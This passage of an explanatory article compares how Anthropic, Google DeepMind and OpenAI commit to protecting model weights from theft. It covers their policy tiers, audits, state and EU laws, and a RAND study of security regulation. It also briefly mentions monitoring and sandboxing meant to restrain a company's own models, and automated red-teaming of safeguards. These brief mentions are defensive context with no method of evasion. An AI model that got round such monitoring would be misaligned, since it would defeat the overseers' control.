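| OpenAI, High (version 2) | A general list of practices | Stated | During development | Release waits for safeguards | Some, through audits |

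Every tier passes the second test, though each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has set no deadline for its SL4 tier, though it publishes dated security goals. The main goal, due in July 2027, does not commit the company to SL4. SL4 is recommended once a model crosses a threshold, but Anthropic has not promised to have it in place by then.

A company can specify much more, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 in October 2024, when it published descriptions of 17 planned controls. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting an employee's approval. Decoys, including fake model weights, would help the company notice intruders, and specialists would sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic called the list non-binding, but a reader could compare it with what the company later built. Anthropic has published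 no such list for SL4.

Anthropic kept its existing protections in 2026 but weakened the consequences of failing to meet ASL-3. Under version 2.2, a shortfall could lead to temporary measures, deletion of weights or a halt to training. Version 3.4 contains no such procedure. Instead, Anthropic promises to follow the practices described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It also says it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A security lapse might therefore lead only to a public explanation several months later.

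Google DeepMind's SL2+ and SL4 tiers differ in detail, but neither is more binding than the other. At both tiers, the company can continue without the recommended security if it considers its actual security adequate.

OpenAI's Critical tier has the strictest deadline and consequence in the table. But the halt ends when OpenAI decides its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI may write the standard while an expensive project is on hold, as it did with Astra. OpenAI has therefore committed to stopping and making a decision, but not to any particular level of security.

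### Who can check

Anthropic has the most ways for people to notice a broken promise. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It hires an outside firm about once a year to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

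That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without learning whether anyone could steal the weights. The reports may contain more on this. The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 edition includes a section on model weight security, but it is in an appendix on monitoring internal use, next to sandboxing and code review, which suggests that it is at least partly about restraining the company's own models.

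OpenAI relies more on conventional audits. It lists certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such audits are useful evidence that a company does what it claims to do, but they do not establish that its controls would stop an intelligence service.

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promised regular third-party security audits and public summaries of the findings. Stein-Perlman was skeptical of this promise in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He pointed out that the 2023 framework had promised independent audits of the company's capability scores, and said OpenAI had ignored that commitment. The new text requires outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, which he called weaker but more honest.

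### What laws and codes add

All three companies have legal duties to protect their models, but they do not necessarily use their scaling policies to meet those duties. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it will use separate documents where the law goes further than the policy or differs from it. OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose.

This separation affects what a government can enforce. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with this requirement, and that document does not contain the instruction to halt at Critical. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy would probably not violate this requirement, though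 SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its scaling policy with a weaker compliance framework. Calvin says the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. State-level security matters for those models because a thief can take the weights before release.

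SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. That includes foreign governments, but the law doesn't mention them or specify how strong the protection must be.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer defines a security goal that identifies the attackers its measures should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. States can only fall under the last category, so a developer has to include them only if it expects them to attack.

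Even so, the code requires a statement of which attackers the security is meant to stop, and OpenAI's scaling policy has no such statement. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it uses under the code. The summary does not specify any class of outside attacker, but the full version may. The EU's AI Office can see the full version, so it may know which attackers OpenAI has in mind even though the public does not.

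New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 came closest to covering state attackers. It would have required developers to describe protection against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", but it did not specify how sophisticated. Later amendments modelled the law more closely on SB 53.

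The White House accord of September 29, 2026 adds little so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could improve the companies' results on the fifth test, but would need a standard to audit against, and none of those three terms sets a security level for model weights.

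### How other dangerous industries enforce security

Governments have dealt with similar problems in other fields. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how US oversight bodies make firms protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and other sensitive assets. It refers to seven regimes but lists eight cases. The researchers also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Relatively few worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part while a new administration was settling in.

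The oversight bodies set up their regimes because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate security. The study reports this belief but does not test it. The economic argument for it is that a firm has too little reason to pay for preventing a breach that would harm the public more than the firm. For example, more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a chemical company would not bear all of their losses from a breach.

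The argument also applies to model weights, though less neatly. A company has a strong commercial reason to stop a foreign state from stealing its weights, because they are a valuable asset. It does not have the same reason to spend enough to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Mitch and colleagues add that competition can discourage a company from investing in security if it thinks its rivals are not investing.

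The research could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how well the regulated firms are protected. The evidence on whether firms follow the rules was better, and it showed that firms' own claims of compliance are unreliable.

In the early years of US health-privacy rules, the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records. The Department of Defense also initially let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, audits of a sample of contractors found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known flaws. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

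These firms had written requirements to follow, backed by law or contract. An AI company's assurance about a standard it has not written down should carry even less weight, though AI companies probably have more money and technical skill than most health-care providers.

The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years. Its standards body could not enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. The body asked for legislation, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise companies.

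Legal rules can also fail. The number of investigators enforcing the health-privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. In 2020, an official review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years. The legal authority for the chemical programme expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce it. A law on AI security would need enough inspectors and regular renewal. If Congress neglected the law, a company's promise might last longer.

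### Arguments instead of lists

Anthropic decided to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of controls. The chemical rules in the RAND study similarly set 18 security objectives and let each site choose how to meet them. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building could control access to that building instead of fencing the whole campus.

Mitch and colleagues find that this flexibility lets firms suit their defences to the site and adopt new methods, and makes them less likely to treat security as box-ticking. But it also lets firms spend too little on security. Mitch and colleagues therefore consider it critical that the overseeing authority review and approve each firm's plan.

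Anthropic has adopted the flexible standard, but no outside authority has to approve its arguments. Anthropic judges them itself, and outside reviewers can only publish their disagreement.

RAND's team compared four ways to govern AI security:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
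| Security as a condition of selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. They expect only the first approach to set a standard high enough to defend against states. They also expect it to bring the largest costs and the greatest risk of slowing American companies while foreign competitors carry on. The current US arrangement is closest to the fourth approach, although SB 53 now requires companies to publish a framework and follow it.

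### What independent ratings measure

Outsiders have rated the companies several times, but mostly on their documents. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores published frameworks on how well companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. In its mid-2025 ratings, Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asks outside experts to grade companies using public information and survey answers. Its *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The index grouped 35 indicators into six areas, none of which was devoted to information security, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more about its tests without making its weights harder to steal. Both assessments also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

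The few estimates of the companies' actual security come from people with relevant experience, not from inspections. Ladish and Thiergart made the most specific ones, and both guessed that most leading companies were around SL2 or SL3. The later guess dates from May 2025. The main independent assessments of 2026, by METR and by Williams and Freund, covered other questions.

An outsider would have trouble rating a company's security directly, even if the company cooperated. A clean record proves little because break-ins can go undetected. Companies may also keep known incidents to themselves, as Stein-Perlman says OpenAI has done. Test attacks are better evidence, but a private tester cannot legally do everything that a state can. The most reliable rating would probably come from inspectors with access to both the company's systems and government intelligence, and they might not be able to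 publish their findings.

### The case for goals

Anthropic defends its goals partly as a way to organise work. Serious security improvements need cooperation from many departments and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function", and thinks its policy worked this way for ASL-3. It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

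Some of the grades are informative. Anthropic had planned to build automated testing that found weaknesses in its safeguards better than entrants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It reported success in October 2026, more than two months early. The system was tested on eight questions from past bounties against three generations of filters, 24 combinations in all. It beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

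Anthropic ran and graded this contest itself, but it had said in advance what would count as success, so readers could see what it was claiming. The main security goal is harder to assess because a company could complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements while leaving the hardest ones undone.

Stronger evidence came in late 2026, when Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, one aim was to better protect model weights before training began. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had caused it.

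Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100. It had set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and replaced some outside software with its own. It might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress in January.

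None of this proves that the published goals caused the work. Anthropic might have done it anyway, and the delay also served other purposes. But Anthropic would have been unlikely to delay its next model for security against theft if it had treated that security as mere publicity.

Another advantage of a goal is that a company can more easily be honest about missing it. Williams and Freund doubted that such honesty would be easy under the old commitment to pause.

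### The case against rules that companies can rewrite

The opposing view is that a standard is a commitment only if it binds the company when the company would prefer to ignore it. If the company can change the standard at that point, the standard is only a plan. Anthropic's ASL-4 security requirement supports this view. Anthropic dropped it after 11 months, before finding that any model needed it, so it never required anything in practice.

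The rules for amending the policies do little to prevent this. Anthropic's board must approve a change, but the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days after making them.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its first annual review that it had completed some evaluations three days later than its three-month schedule allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one encouraged rushed testing. The lapse was trivial, few companies would have reported it, and the explanation for the extension was reasonable. But Anthropic was able to change a deadline it had missed, and it could use the same procedure to change a much more important requirement.

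Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leaders want, and doubts that its safety group or board would successfully object.

The evidence that public goals work comes mostly from cases in which the company wanted the result and could achieve it without giving up much. ASL-3 occupied a modest share of staff, and Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks. Protection against states would probably require far more, and Anthropic would need it just when its model could automate research and was most valuable. A public goal is least likely to be enough under that pressure. The old promise might not have held either, since Anthropic could and did rewrite it.

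A rule that someone else enforces would be harder to escape. Business Today reports that Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards for the whole industry, with regulators able to stop training or deployment. He also proposes mandatory audits and embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could check security that outsiders now have to take on trust. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal for how governments could support them by December 15, 2026.
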